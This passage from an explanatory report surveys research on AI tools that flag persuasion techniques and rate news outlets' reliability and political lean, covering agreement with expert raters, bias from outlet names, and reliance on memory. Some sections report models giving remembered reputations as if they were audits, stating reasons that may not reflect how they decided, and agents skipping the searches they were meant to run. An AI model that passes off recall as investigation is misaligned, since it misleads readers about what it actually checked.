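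Good results in one language may not carry over to another. The small model got worse at Arabic after Kmainasi and colleagues trained it on English alone. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models, mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, could sort sentences into six broad groups of techniques. The best scores were 0.40 in Bulgarian, 0.36 in Polish and 0.28 in Russian. Afroz and colleagues tested prompted systems on Indian news in English, using articles chosen partly for their difficulty. The best system scored 0.36, while human annotators scored 0.63 against one another on a similar measure.

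Piskorski and colleagues also explain why some techniques are hard even for people to spot. The evidence for them lies partly outside the sentence. A reader can spot a straw man only by remembering what the opponent really argued, and a false equivalence only by knowing the subject well enough to see that the comparison fails.

Even if a detector found every persuasion technique in a text, their number would be weak evidence of manipulation. Politicians who argue openly for a cause use the same techniques as propagandists. Piskorski and colleagues studied Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and found at least one technique in about half of all sentences.

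### Highlighting rhetoric as people read

Forethought proposes a tool that would flag misleading rhetoric in whatever a person is reading. It would underline minor problems and use coloured highlights for different kinds of manipulation, with a one-line explanation for each. Readers could hide any category they found unhelpful. Writers could run the same tool on a draft, much as they use a spelling checker.

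The software would work in five steps.

1. It splits the text into claims, including implied ones.
2. It fetches the relevant passages from any works the text cites, along with other background.
3. It checks for each type of problem, such as insinuation or selective quotation.
4. It estimates how serious each problem is.
5. It chooses which problems to show, so that the page doesn't fill up with repetitive warnings.

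The second step goes beyond the SemEval task, which included only techniques that annotators could judge without consulting other sources. Suppose a councillor says, "The park would be a disaster without a new road," and a newspaper quotes only "the park would be a disaster". The quoted words are real and the sentence reads normally, so the software can catch the omission only if it finds the full speech.

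Simpler tools already exist. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights sentences containing any of 23 persuasion techniques, with a slider that sets the minimum confidence for highlighting. Across nine languages, its F1 score was 0.42 overall but 0.24 when every technique counted equally, because it did poorly on the rare ones.

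Forethought also estimates the cost of running its tool all the time. A person might read 30 pages in an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software calls a language model five times for each sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens, the total for the hour is

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens

Forethought estimates that this would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with more expensive models. At $3 per million tokens, it would cost $9 an hour, which is too much for most people, although Forethought thinks its token estimate is probably too high. As with audits, readers could share the cost, since marking up one page would take only 100,000 tokens, or 30 cents. Forethought suggests starting with marked-up versions of articles from major publications.

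Mistaken highlights may be a bigger obstacle than cost. As with fact-checking, even a tool with a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real problems in a careful newspaper. Suppose only six of the 600 sentences that someone reads in an hour are misleading. A tool that catches 80% of misleading sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others would show about five correct highlights and 30 mistaken ones. A reader who judges the newspaper by the number of highlights will think worse of it than it deserves.

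### Late-night jokes and "very low" reliability

Software that treats tone as a sign of unreliability can give low ratings to harmless articles. In 2023, The Messenger, a new US news site, announced that it would use AI from the company Seekr to check its articles against journalistic standards. Seekr scored articles on factors such as "title exaggeration", "subjectivity", "clickbait" and "personal attack". According to Axios' *Newsrooms try AI to check for bias and error*, its reporter took less than a minute to find a harmless Messenger story that Seekr had rated "very low". The story was a round-up of jokes by Stephen Colbert and Jimmy Kimmel about Kevin McCarthy's removal as Speaker of the House of Representatives.

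Axios concluded that the software must have treated Colbert's and Kimmel's jokes as subjective writing and personal attacks. The jokes were both, but the article was quoting the comedians and presented their words as jokes. The article's reliability depended on whether they had really told them. An auditor should therefore identify the kind of article first and separate an outlet's own words from those it quotes.

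Word lists are especially prone to flagging good reporting as propaganda. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a method for measuring persuasion in text, counts "according to" and "researchers found" as signs of a propagandist's appeal to authority, and "corrupt" as loaded language. The sentence "According to the judgment, the mayor took bribes and was corrupt" would trigger both, even though reporters should name the source of a serious accusation.

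Missing calmly worded propaganda can do more harm than wrongly flagging strong language. The American Petroleum Institute's site what-is-fracking.com was calm and well designed, so a check of its tone would have flagged little. Software that penalises strong language would also penalise angry victims and satirists. Kmainasi and colleagues warn that people could use propaganda detectors to suppress legitimate criticism and satire, and recommend keeping trained human reviewers involved.

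### From flagged sentences to a verdict on an outlet

An auditor can't rate an outlet simply by averaging the flags on its articles, because an article's subject affects its wording. If two newspapers differ in flags per 100 sentences, the difference may partly reflect the subjects they cover.

| Newspaper | Flags on crime | Flags on council meetings | Share of coverage about crime | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
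| A | 12 | 2 | 80% | 10.0 |
| B | 15 | 4 | 20% | 6.2 |

Newspaper A is calmer than B on both subjects but gets more flags overall because it publishes more crime stories. A fair comparison uses articles of the same kind about the same events, since an outlet with a large opinion section will contain more loaded language. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that allows something close to this. It labels individual articles from major US publishers by topic, tone, political lean and type (report, analysis or opinion).

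Comparing articles about the same event removes one source of error, but the judging model can still be wrong. *NewsLens* (Bose, 2026) used a small open model to score 15 articles on four subjects for manipulation, from 0 to 1. On the war in Ukraine, an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, scored 0.2 and one from The Guardian scored 0.6. The software showed the model only the first 1,500 characters of each article, and one article is weak evidence about an outlet. An article on Kashmir by the Indian broadcaster NDTV scored 0.2 with one model and 0.6 with another. With so few articles, Bose found no statistically significant differences between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

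Small samples are a problem for accuracy ratings too. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five older models could grade outlets' factual reporting from summaries of five articles per outlet. The models' grades matched Media Bias/Fact Check's 25% to 68% of the time.

### What an article leaves out

Software can find and highlight loaded words in a text, but not the facts that the text leaves out. The SemEval organisers excluded "card stacking", the selective use of facts to favour one side, because annotators would have had to compare several sources.

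Misleading omissions are easier to detect when a complete version of the text exists. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tests whether software can recognise news previews that mislead by omission, using the full story as the standard. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for facts missing from AI summaries by changing a fact in the original document and measuring how much the summary's likelihood changes. If the summary includes the fact, its likelihood should change a lot. But no document contains everything that matters about a real event, so an auditor has to build its own standard from other reports.

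Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, did this with articles from 41 news outlets about 82 controversial events. Their software gathers all the statements that any outlet made about an event, and a model decides which are important. The software then checks whether each article contains every important statement, in any wording:

missing statements = important statements about the event − statements in this article

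If five newspapers report that a court has fined a factory for polluting a river, and four of them add that the factory broke the same rule last year, the software would list the earlier offence as missing from the fifth report. One such gap proves little, so Jaradat and colleagues propose comparing outlets by their average number of missing statements over many events.

Their best model judged importance correctly 90% of the time on a test set in which about 65% of the statements were important. That is a good result, but the test covered only this step, and the researchers had removed statements on which the human annotators disagreed. Many real disputes about omission are about whether the missing fact was important.

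A simpler check is to list the people and groups that have a stake in a story. *Data-Augmented and Retrieval-Augmented Context Enrichment in Chinese Media Bias Detection* (2023) counts it as omission when an article says nothing about a group that appears in other reports, and as framing when the article includes the group but gives it too little weight. The Calder Ferry Courier's warehouse coverage rarely quoted opponents, so it would raise both concerns.

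Missing comparisons need a different check, because a report can include every group and still leave them out. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) lists eight common types of omission, including "comparative omission", where a report leaves out the figures readers need to judge a statistic. The Mill Road headline is an example, since "up 50%" sounds much less alarming beside "from two crashes to three".

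All these comparisons depend on another source having reported the missing fact. If every outlet relies on the same press release, they may all leave out the same thing, and the agent will find no gap. Where a small town has only one newspaper, the agent has to compare the paper's articles with council minutes and court records instead. The agent also has to check publication times, because a reporter can't be blamed for leaving out something that nobody knew until the next day.

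## How far AI ratings agree with expert raters

Researchers usually test automated ratings of news outlets by comparing them with ratings from NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check. This measures agreement with expert raters, which can differ a lot from accuracy.

Suppose an expert rater sorts outlets into reliable and unreliable and gets 90% right, and a model agrees with the expert on 90% of them. The model's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It would be 100% if the model disagreed only where the expert was wrong, and 80% if the model repeated all the expert's mistakes and added as many of its own. A model that learned about outlets partly from the experts' published ratings will probably score near the bottom of that range.

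The experts also disagree with one another. *LLMs Left, right, and center* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) gives the example of The Economist, which Media Bias/Fact Check places in the political centre and AllSides and Ad Fontes Media place slightly to the left. Disagreements about reliability are less common. Research cited in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* found a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's and Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. Because the two sets of ratings differ, no model could match both completely.

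Agreement with expert raters doesn't show how a model reached its rating. A model could give Reuters the same high rating because Reuters was often described as reliable in its training data, or because it had just checked a sample of Reuters stories. Only checking stories would help with a site that opened last month, because the site wouldn't be in the training data.

### Six models and 2,286 news sites

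The most detailed comparison is *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, October 2025). The researchers tried to download the homepages of 7,715 English-language outlets and ended up with 2,286 active sites that all six of their models could classify. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of these reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Each model received the text of the homepage and had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", without a definition of either word. The models, which included Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, date from 2024 and early 2025.

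All six models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly called 32% of these unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Part of the problem may be that a homepage seldom shows how an outlet handles corrections or who owns it, and NewsGuard's raters look at both.

Loru and colleagues also compared the models with Media Bias/Fact Check on 916 of the sites. The models were often more than 90% accurate on sites with high or low credibility. Of the medium-credibility sites, GPT-4o mini rated 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini split them more evenly between reliable and unreliable. Neither label is correct for a medium-credibility site, so these figures mainly show how credible a site must be for each model to rate it reliable.

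The models were more likely to wrongly call a reliable outlet unreliable if it leaned right, and they tended to be too generous to outlets in the centre and on the left. This is an error asymmetry, a difference between groups of sources in how often the auditor misjudges them. Loru and colleagues think extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training data, so a model may confuse legitimate right-leaning journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. They don't attribute the asymmetry to partisan preference. The researchers repeatedly drew 40 outlets at random from each combination of political leaning and NewsGuard verdict but didn't match the samples by score, so some of the difference could also come from right-leaning outlets that only just passed NewsGuard's threshold.

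### How many warnings would be right

Nearly half the sites in this test were unreliable. If unreliable sources are rarer among those an auditor checks, a larger share of its warnings will be wrong. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 sources, of which 100 are unreliable. It catches 90% of the unreliable ones and wrongly flags 33% of the rest, which is close to what GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick did. It would then issue 90 correct warnings and 297 wrong ones, so about 77% of its warnings would be wrong.

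| | Unreliable sources | Reliable sources | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Passed | 10 | 603 | 613 |

Only 90 of the 387 flags (23%) are correct. With the same error rates, about 72% of the flags would have been correct on Loru and colleagues' set of sites. For half of its flags among the 1,000 sources to be correct, the auditor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 33% to 10%.

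A pass is much more dependable, since 98% of the sources that passed are reliable. But 90% of all the sources are reliable, so a pass raises the chance that a source is reliable by only eight percentage points. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The auditor rates 693 of the 1,000 sources correctly, while a program that called every source reliable would rate 900 correctly without identifying any of the unreliable ones.

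### Ratings from a web address

Loru and colleagues found that models produced similar ratings with and without the homepage. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 when it received only the web address and 0.86 when it had the homepage. The GPT model scored 0.77 from the address and 0.79 with the homepage, while a coin toss would score about 0.5.

Some addresses contain a clue, as "secretcures.example" would, but "reuters.com" doesn't show how carefully Reuters checks its stories, so the models must have relied largely on associations from their training. Even when the models saw homepages, the scores don't measure only how well they examined evidence, because a model can recognise the name at the top of the page.

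Hernandes and Corsi found something similar for political bias. They asked GPT-4 to place 5,877 outlets on a seven-point scale from far left to far right, using only their web addresses. The model's labels correlated with Media Bias/Fact Check's at 0.89, but it labelled only 1,975 outlets (33.6%). It could decline to label an outlet, and did so most often for obscure outlets and those that Media Bias/Fact Check places in the centre. Its labels would therefore make the press look more polarised than it is.

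GPT-4's labels were 0.08 points further left than Media Bias/Fact Check's on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-4 could usually tell left-wing outlets from right-wing ones, but it was poor at ranking left-wing outlets by how far left they were. Among outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check considers left-wing, the two sets of labels had a correlation of only 0.12.

The researchers then asked GPT-4 again about 50 of the outlets it had not labeled, this time requesting reasons. It still could not label 48 of them and cited a lack of information. Leaving an outlet unlabeled is better than inventing a label, but it gives readers no help with the outlets they are least likely to know.

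### Agents that could search but seldom did

An agent with a search tool could look for evidence instead of relying on memory. Loru and colleagues tested such agents on 71 outlets in the first version of *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025). The agents, built on Gemini and GPT, could open any page of a site, search the web and have another model analyse a text. They had to choose their own criteria, work through them one at a time and report each step. Their instructions forbade using prior knowledge or searching for human ratings.

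| Agent | Outlets for which it read specific articles | Outlets for which it searched the web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 21% | 23% |
| GPT | 33% | 20% |

For roughly four in five outlets, the agents looked at nothing outside the outlet's own site. They did this partly because their instructions described web search as a fallback. An agent that worked this way would probably not have found out who was behind what-is-fracking.com. The models are now old, and these figures depend on the agents' own reports of what they did.

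For the later version, Loru and colleagues compared 50 non-experts with a set of Gemini agents, giving both the same procedure for judging 31 Italian outlets. The agents chose the five most important of six questions, which covered factual accuracy, manipulative language, named authors, declared ownership, diversity of views and professional writing. They then read the homepage and up to two articles and scored the outlet on each question from 1 to 5.

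People and agents ranked the questions differently. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that people apply standards in context, while models approximate them from patterns in language. But the people's verdicts matched NewsGuard's only about as often as random guesses would. What people did differently from the agents therefore helped little with this task, perhaps because a homepage and two articles contain too little of what NewsGuard's raters look for.

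### "Epistemia"

Loru and colleagues coined "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces verification. Readers may assume that a fluent paragraph on why a newspaper is trustworthy is based on an investigation, because it reads as if it were.

Part of the researchers' evidence comes from the words the models gave as reasons for their ratings. For reliable sites, these included "local news" and "factual reporting". For unreliable sites, they included "conspiracy", and the homepage words the models picked as decisive included "trump", "biden" and "deep state". Right-leaning terms appeared almost only in descriptions of unreliable sites. But American news sites mention the president whether or not they are reliable. The researchers call this evidence indirect, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The ratings based on web addresses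 alone support the researchers' case better.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the argument to AI in general. It lists seven differences between human and machine judgement, including experience, motivation and causal reasoning, and describes epistemia as "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Walter Quattrociocchi, one of Loru's co-authors, argues in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) that a language model cannot check its output against the world.

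That claim is too strong for an agent that can open a company register and compare it with an article. Relying on reputation also may not separate models from people, since Quattrociocchi's own description of how people judge a headline includes what they already expect of the outlet. It is sensible to trust a newspaper because of its record if that record is real and up to date. The concern is better founded when a model presents a remembered reputation as the result of an audit.

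Models sometimes fail to examine evidence even when they are able to. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models criticised every flawed statistical claim when shown it alone and told to review the statistics. When the same claim appeared among four sources, they mostly stopped criticising it. The models found a source with impossible statistics more credible than one with no statistics, and explicit instructions to verify did not close the gap. An auditing agent weighs several sources at once, so it could have the same problem.

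### Using the experts' own questions

A model can follow an expert's rating method without examining the outlet itself. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer 18 questions about each outlet, such as where it stood on gun control and how accurate its reporting was. For political bias, they also used Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left and right on 16 policy areas, from taxes to abortion. They then trained other programs to convert the answers into grades, using outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had already graded as examples.

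| Task | Always guessing the most common grade | GPT-3.5, from the outlet's name | Questions plus a trained program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual reporting, three grades | 57.1% | 51.0% | 80.6% |
| Political bias, three labels | 42.7% | 63.6% | 93.5% |

These are large improvements, but GPT-3.5 answered the questions without reading any articles. Its instructions for the policy areas were to "consider your training data as evidence". The method draws out more of what the model remembers, and the trained program learns how Media Bias/Fact Check grades. Accuracy was lower for less popular outlets and for those outside the United States, as one would expect if the model relied mostly on memory. The questions were also not essential for rating political bias, since a larger model, Llama 3 70B, got 87.4% of those labels right from the outlet's name alone.

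*Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing how well AI examines evidence. The researchers removed publisher and author names from 352 articles by 34 Italian publishers, so that reputation would not influence the human annotators. Two of three annotators answered questions about each article, and GPT-4o answered the same questions. These covered the type of article, whether the headline fitted the text, whether the opening summarised the facts, whether the article attacked anyone, and how biased and sensational it was.

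They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a person and a model each call 90 of 100 headlines accurate. If each picked those 90 at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the headlines. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

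| Question | Kappa with original answers | Kappa with two answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the article attack a person or group? | 0.71 | Already had two |
| How biased is it? | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| How sensational is it? | 0.17 | 0.55 |

On the four-point sensationalism scale, GPT-4o rated only 84 articles completely neutral in tone, while the annotators rated 188 that way. Most of its errors were off by one step, such as "quite neutral" instead of "neutral". Merging the four answers into two hides many of these errors, which accounts for part of the improvement in its scores. The scores cover only articles on which the two annotators agreed, which were probably the easier ones.

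None of the questions tested whether an article was true. A false story passes the headline test if the headline matches the story. Pratelli and colleagues also left out ownership, funding and editorial independence, because the text of an article rarely reveals them. GPT-4o could therefore help an expert rater read articles, but someone else would have to do the rest of the audit.

### When the answers are in the training data

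Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the open web, and academic papers and news stories cite them. A language model's training data may therefore include a site's rating. If a researcher then compares the model's rating of that site with the published one, the test partly measures whether the model memorized the answer. Loru and colleagues told their agents to ignore prior knowledge, but such an instruction doesn't remove what a model learned in training.

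*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* describes a test of nine models by Yang and Menczer. The models' credibility ratings correlated with one another at 0.79 but with the experts' ratings at only about 0.50. Models that learned from much the same web pages can share the same mistakes, so a second model's agreement is only weak evidence that a rating is right.

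New outlets offer a better test because a model can't remember a site that didn't exist when its training ended. In the same 2026 paper, the system that read articles matched expert ratings 92% of the time on 60 sites, compared with about 56% for GPT-5.5 working from memory. Always guessing the same rating would have matched 33%. Half of the sites launched after Llama 3.3 came out, and the rest were established sites represented only by newer articles. GPT-5.5 is newer than Llama 3.3 and may have known some of the new sites, so its score may overstate how well a model can rate unfamiliar sites from memory.

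The researchers also tried Mujahid and colleagues' method on their full set of 300 sites, with five grades for factual reporting. It was right 85% of the time. Most of its errors were on the 30 new sites, which is good evidence that the method depends on memory.

Even when GPT-5.5, a recent model, read up to five articles from each site, it matched the three-level credibility rating only 59% of the time on the full set. The researchers' own system reached 88%, but it used more articles, searched for evidence about them and had learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites. GPT-5.5 had to guess where Media Bias/Fact Check draws the line between medium and high. So some of the difference probably reflects knowledge of the rater's standards rather than better examination of the articles.

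Researchers can also separate memory from evidence by keeping the article and changing only the outlet's name. In Liao and Cao's 2026 experiment, *Brand-as-Memory*, that change was enough to shift a model's credibility judgement. But if Media Bias/Fact Check supplies the right answers, even a test with new sites and hidden names measures agreement with its ratings rather than accuracy. Its credibility rating takes account of an outlet's traffic and age, so a careful outlet can score lower because it is new. To measure accuracy, researchers would need to check a random sample of each outlet's claims against documents and see whether the AI auditor's rating predicts the error rate.

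### Cheap agreement

Some researchers argue that inexpensive ratings that agree with the experts' are useful however the model produces them. Pratelli and colleagues point out that assessing one publisher by hand can take months, including the time to train annotators. Hernandes and Corsi call GPT-4 a scalable and cost-effective way to label political bias, though they want people to check its work. Loru and colleagues also accept that the models are still useful.

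If a rating organisation's staff reviewed only the 387 sources that the invented auditor flagged, they would find 90 of the 100 unreliable sources without having to check all 1,000. The 297 false alarms would take up staff time but do little harm to the outlets, as long as nobody published the flags before the review.

The reply is weaker when there is no review. Readers can already look up expert ratings of well-known outlets, so an AI's imperfect copy of those ratings adds little. A copy would be more valuable for obscure and new outlets, but those are the ones the models know least about. Researchers who label thousands of outlets can tolerate random mistakes because they tend to cancel out, but mistakes that fall mainly on right-leaning outlets don't cancel out.

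How an AI auditor reaches a rating also matters when an outlet changes, or when it objects to its rating. A model that relies on a newspaper's good reputation will keep recommending it after a new owner dismisses the reporters. If an editor asks why the newspaper received a low rating, an auditor that examined evidence can show the false claims and the documents that contradict them, while one that relied on reputation can only come up with reasons afterwards.

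## Bias in the model that does the judging

An auditor that rates outlets by reputation repeats any unfairness in that reputation. This unfairness is hard to prove because outlets differ in quality, so even a fair auditor may give one group of outlets lower ratings than another.

### Unequal ratings and unequal errors

Suppose a country has 100 left-leaning outlets, 20 of which really are unreliable, and 100 right-leaning outlets, 40 of which really are unreliable. Two auditors rate all 200.

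| | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditor A: flagged | 26 | 42 |
| Auditor A: reliable but flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Auditor A: unreliable but passed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Auditor B: flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Auditor B: reliable but flagged | 12 of 80 (15%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Auditor B: unreliable but passed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

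Auditor A flags many more outlets on the right than on the left, but it makes mistakes equally often in both groups, so it has no error asymmetry. Auditor B has one, even though it flags 30 outlets on each side. It is three times as likely to wrongly flag a reliable outlet on the left as one on the right, and it misses a third of the unreliable outlets on the right.

This calculation needs a correct list of unreliable outlets. Researchers use expert ratings instead, which may themselves be slanted, as some conservatives say NewsGuard's are. Suppose the experts wrongly rate ten reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable. An auditor that copied these mistakes would appear to make no errors, while one that judged every outlet correctly would seem to miss 10 of the 50 right-leaning outlets rated unreliable and none of the left-leaning ones, so it would look lenient towards the right.

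### Political lean, by default and on request

Yang and Menczer (2023) compared models with experts in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. For the version published in 2025, they gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site from 0 to 1. They compared these ratings with a combination of six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the correlations between the models' ratings and the experts' ranged from 0.45 to 0.55.

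To look for political lean, Yang and Menczer used 2,683 sites for which earlier researchers had measured whether registered Democrats or Republicans in the US shared them more on Twitter. The experts tended to rate the left-leaning sites higher, so a simple comparison of the models' ratings would have been misleading. They calculated a difference for each site instead:

rating bias = model's rating − experts' rating

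All of the nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini were significantly more generous to left-leaning sites than to right-leaning ones. This fits with Loru and colleagues' finding that errors fell more heavily on right-leaning outlets.

Yang and Menczer report the lean as a t-statistic, which grows with the number of sites, so it shows that the lean is unlikely to be chance but not how large it is. Subtracting the experts' ratings from the model's can also make a cautious model look politically biased. Suppose the experts' ratings average 0.8 for left-leaning sites and 0.5 for right-leaning ones, and a cautious model moves every rating halfway towards 0.5. Its averages are 0.65 and 0.5, so its rating bias is −0.15 for the left and 0 for the right. It seems to favour the right, although politics played no part. A model that exaggerated the experts' differences would seem to favour the left. Comparing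 left-leaning and right-leaning sites with the same expert rating would avoid this problem.

The researchers then added a sentence telling each model that it identified as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. As Republicans, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. As Democrats, all except o1-mini favoured left-leaning ones. As Independents, five had no significant lean, and the other four leaned left, but less than they did as Democrats. The ratings the models gave as Independents were also closer to the experts' than their default ratings.

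A single sentence was therefore enough to change how a model rated a newspaper. Many AI assistants remember what users tell them, so a reader who has mentioned voting Republican might get a different audit than a neighbour who has not. Yang and Menczer did not test this, but they warn that models tailored to users' views could strengthen echo chambers.

### Changing the name and keeping the text

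Researchers can do without expert ratings by keeping a text the same and changing only the outlet's name on it.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outlet's name affects how models judge its stories, using twelve mostly small models from six companies. The researchers took pairs of machine-written stories on the same topic, put an outlet's name on each, and asked which story better met journalistic standards. They then rotated the names and counted how often each outlet won. If names made no difference, every outlet would win about half the time. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the win rates had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 18 percentage points. When the same model compared only the names, the figure was 29 points, about what it would be if the model always followed a fixed ranking of the outlets.

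The researchers also used real articles on 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models tended to choose left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the models' choices followed the names, and models picked right-leaning articles labeled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Some skew against right-leaning articles was present even without the names, and the names added to it. The skew without names could come from bias against the content or from real differences in quality, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

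*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in the sources that models cite in their answers. The models favoured outlets known to be left-leaning, rather than left-leaning text. They identified an outlet's politics almost perfectly from its name but poorly from an article.

A real outlet's name brings its politics, fame and past scandals with it. To separate the type of source from all this, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, invented the sources. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. They measured how much the answer depended on the sources:

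source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model sees two tables, one giving a person's birth year as 1970 and the other as 1972, and assigns 1970 a probability of 50%. If that probability rises to 65% when the 1970 table comes from a civil registry and the 1972 table from a social media user, the source preference is 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. Across 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders, the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

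Repetition could reverse this order. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice and a government table once, all 13 models switched to the social media user, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Two tables from different users had a similar effect, at 34 points, but a single table that named both users had an effect of only 6 points. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of people behind it, so a copied press release could easily mislead them.

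Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Extra training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to answer as if the repeated table had appeared once. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 78% to 79%. In one comparison, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources over tables with no source. The result is promising, but it comes from one small model and simple tables, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step.

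Liao and Cao tested models that read images, as an agent does when it works from screenshots of web pages. They placed six neutral articles under the mastheads of eight outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check gives four of the outlets, including Reuters and the BBC, high credibility ratings and the other four, including The Sun and the National Enquirer, low ones. Each article had two versions with the same basic facts. The well-sourced version cited named people and public records, while the poorly sourced one used anonymous sources and sensational wording.

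The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model from Alibaba. These are its chances of answering "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the page was a credible news source, converted from its average scores:

| Outlet on the masthead | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-rated | 99% | 83% |
| Low-rated | 27% | 1% |

Changing the outlet moved the score by about 5.8 points on the model's underlying scale, and changing the sourcing moved it by about 3.3, so the outlet's effect was about 1.8 times as large. This ratio ranged from 0.44 to 3.44 across the seven models tested and was above 1 for five of them. A famous reporter's byline or a quoted expert had much less effect than the outlet.

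Qwen could tell the two versions apart. When asked whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended on the text, not the masthead. But the main question was whether the page was a credible "news source", which gave the model some reason to judge the outlet instead of the article. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much the masthead would matter in a check of a single story.

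Telling Qwen to weigh only the evidence reduced the gap between high-rated and low-rated outlets by 89%, while directly adjusting the model's internal activity reduced it by 41%. Yet when Khan and colleagues told their models to ignore preconceptions about outlets, the instruction had little effect and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. One possible reason is that Liao and Cao wrote their two versions to differ sharply in sourcing, which gave the model an obvious difference to judge by instead of the outlet's name. Real articles about the same event often differ much less, so an auditor should test such an instruction on ordinary news before relying on it.

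### When a name is good evidence

How much weight an outlet's record deserves depends on what other evidence is available. In terms of odds, the calculation is

odds that a claim is true = odds from the outlet's record × strength of the new evidence

Suppose 3% of one newspaper's claims are false and 30% of another's. An auditor that can't check a claim should give it a 97% chance of being true if it comes from the first newspaper and a 70% chance if it comes from the second. If the auditor then finds a court record that it would be 50 times as likely to find if the claim were true than if it were false, the chances rise to 99.9% and 99.2%, and which newspaper made the claim hardly matters any more. A model that still doubted the second newspaper's claim would be treating the newspaper's reputation as stronger evidence than the court record. Liao and Cao's experiment only partly fits this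 example because Qwen, unlike an agent, could not open the records that the articles cited, and a dishonest outlet might have invented them.

An author's name is poor evidence when it reflects something that has little to do with accuracy, such as nationality. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models assess 4,800 statements on 24 topics, such as vaccination and climate policy. All four models agreed less with the same statements when the researchers attributed them to a Chinese person. The effect was strongest in the Chinese model DeepSeek. The University of Zurich's account of the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, reports that DeepSeek's agreement fell by up to 75% on geopolitical topics such as Taiwan.

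Most cases are less clear. Liao and Cao consider the models' preferences mostly warranted, since Qwen's ranking of the eight outlets correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's. But with so few outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1. Qwen also ranked the Daily Mail above the Daily Mirror, the reverse of Media Bias/Fact Check's order. Preferring a government agency to a newspaper makes sense when checking a date of birth, but not when checking whether that government committed war crimes. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own situation.

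An auditor that compiles track records for sources has a stronger reason to ignore their names. Suppose a famous newspaper and an obscure one each publish 100 claims. The auditor can settle 90 of each newspaper's claims using documents, and three of those 90 are false. If it decides the other ten by reputation, accepting the famous newspaper's claims and rejecting the obscure one's, it will report error rates of 3% and 13%. Those figures seem to confirm the newspapers' reputations, even though the auditor found no difference between them in the claims it could settle. The next year, it could use the figures to justify the same decisions. To avoid this, it should leave each newspaper's other ten claims unresolved.

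### Outlets that models know little about

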